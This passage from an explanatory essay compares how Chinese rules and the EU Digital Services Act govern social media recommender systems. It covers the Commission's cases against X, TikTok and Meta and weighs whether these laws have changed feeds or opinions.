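The Chinese rules let users delete every tag about themselves but give them no right to a home page with different values. Defenders of the rules can point out that no feed is neutral. Su Hua, a co-founder of the video platform Kuaishou, has said that an algorithm's values are those of the people behind it. The Cyberspace Administration of China bases its case, in *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, on the growing part that algorithms play in work and daily life. Neither point shows that a government should choose the values.

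### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest European duties apply to very large platforms, those that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which platforms qualify and enforces these duties under the Act (Peers, 2026).

Article 27 requires any online platform that uses a recommender system to describe the system's main ranking parameters in its terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

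Under Article 34, very large platforms must, at least once a year, assess several kinds of risk, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (quoted in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*). They must also consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks they find.

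The Act does not define a healthy civic debate or require any particular range of views. In terms of Mariano and Frasca's cost function, the platform may keep rewarding engagement, but it must add penalties for certain harms and justify their weights. The Chinese rules add a reward for content that promotes a particular viewpoint.

Article 40 lets researchers collect public data, and lets approved researchers also request internal data to study the risks the Act covers. Public data is not enough for Chen and Zaman's test for biased shadow banning, but internal data could be if the platform kept records and the regulator approved the request.

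### Where the Commission's cases stand

The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it took three further steps to examine X's recommender system (EUbusiness, *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act*). A year later it widened that part of the case (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The wider case covers X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

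The European Commission's list of enforcement steps, updated on 6 November 2026, includes no decision on X's recommender system, almost three years after the case began. The Commission has penalised X only over other issues, fining it €120 million in December 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to public data. TeleSíntese's *X, de Elon Musk, se curva à Lei de Serviços Digitais europeia* (2026) reports that the action plan the Commission accepted in July 2026 gives X six months to improve its advertising records and researchers' access.

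The case against TikTok has gone further. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials called it EU regulators' first direct challenge to the engagement-based recommender system of a major social media platform (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules.

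The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to rely more on what users say they want. This would change what the feedback loop measures, since people may keep watching something that upsets them. But stated preferences, like other kinds of user choice, do not guarantee variety.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" (Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026) and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped to earn $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). Six per cent of that would be about $11 billion, though fines so far have been far smaller.

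Cases about political content have moved more slowly. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta, partly over its policy of making political posts less prominent on Facebook and Instagram. In December 2024, after Romania's presidential vote, it opened a case about TikTok and elections. By 6 November 2026 it had listed no decision that either company had broken the law on these points. Its July 2026 findings against Meta concerned addictive design, including personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). The commitments it secured from Meta on 3 December deal with reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

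### Too weak, or too much power?

Some critics think the DSA trusts platforms too much. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok, and argues that self-assessment cannot work if a platform decides which services to include. The proceedings also have no fixed deadlines. The Commission answers that it wants to solve problems, not to punish, and that TikTok has cooperated, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*.

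Others think the Act gives officials too much influence over speech. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued in a 2025 report that the Act compels censorship worldwide. In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to support X's court challenge to its fine. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

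In the TikTok case, officials stressed that they were not asking for any video to be removed, which answers the charge of censorship in its narrow sense. But a regulator that can demand changes in how often people see lawful posts could still steer opinion in a political case. The phrase "negative effects on civic discourse" gives the Commission considerable discretion. So far it has used its power over feeds mainly where the harm is to health, so nobody knows how it would use that power on political content.

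### Leaving the loop

The two laws divide the parts of the control loop as follows:

| Part of the loop | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | The state, for prominent content; the platform, for the rest | The platform, subject to review of the harms |
| Who measures people | The platform, with limits on tags | The platform; the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time |
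| Who can inspect | Regulators; the public sees a short description | The Commission, auditors and approved researchers; users see the main parameters |
| Who can leave | Users can turn off personalisation | Users of very large platforms can turn off profiling |

People who leave a personalised feed can still be steered, because a platform can show everyone the same slanted posts without profiling them. If each post drew people a tenth of the way toward its position, as in De Pasquale and colleagues' simulation, ten posts with the same position would shrink the distance between any two viewers' opinions to 35% of what it was. Real posts probably have much less effect. Article 11 of the Chinese rules relies on this kind of steering, since it covers the home page and trending lists that everyone sees. European law does not require the version without profiling to be politically balanced.

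A user's choice to leave a personalised feed also has to last. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of a feed without profiling, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the personalised one. Meta said it would appeal. Even a lasting choice may not undo earlier effects, since switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the shift in its users' views.

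### Have the laws changed feeds or opinions?

Both laws have changed the controls that users see. TikTok and Meta gave Europeans options without personalisation in August 2023, just before the DSA's duties began to apply to them, and Chinese platforms announced new tools after the campaign. It is much less clear whether the content people see has changed.

Article 12 of the Chinese rules encourages platforms to break up runs of similar videos, but this may not reduce repetition enough. TikTok already does it, and the Commission found that its version does not sufficiently reduce repetition, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The effect depends heavily on how strict the technique is. A rule against showing two similar videos in a row would still let 100 of the next 200 be about weight loss. TikTok does not state in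 its 2025 risk report how much repetition it tolerates, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). Douyin, which has the same parent company, may use a stricter version.

Isola also points out that TikTok judges its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by how they change the feed. The company supports its risk rating with figures on removed videos, although the technique applies to videos that it leaves up. Martin, citing Bloomberg's reporting, describes an internal review showing that TikTok at one time withheld from about 10% of its users changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok could offer better evidence by comparing that group's feeds with everyone else's, which would show whether the changes worked. Approved researchers could request this kind of internal data under Article 40.

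Enforcement of these laws has produced no evidence that political views in China or the EU have changed, or that they have become more or less varied. The Chinese campaign's checks covered settings, addiction and personal data, and the Commission's case against TikTok concerns mental health.
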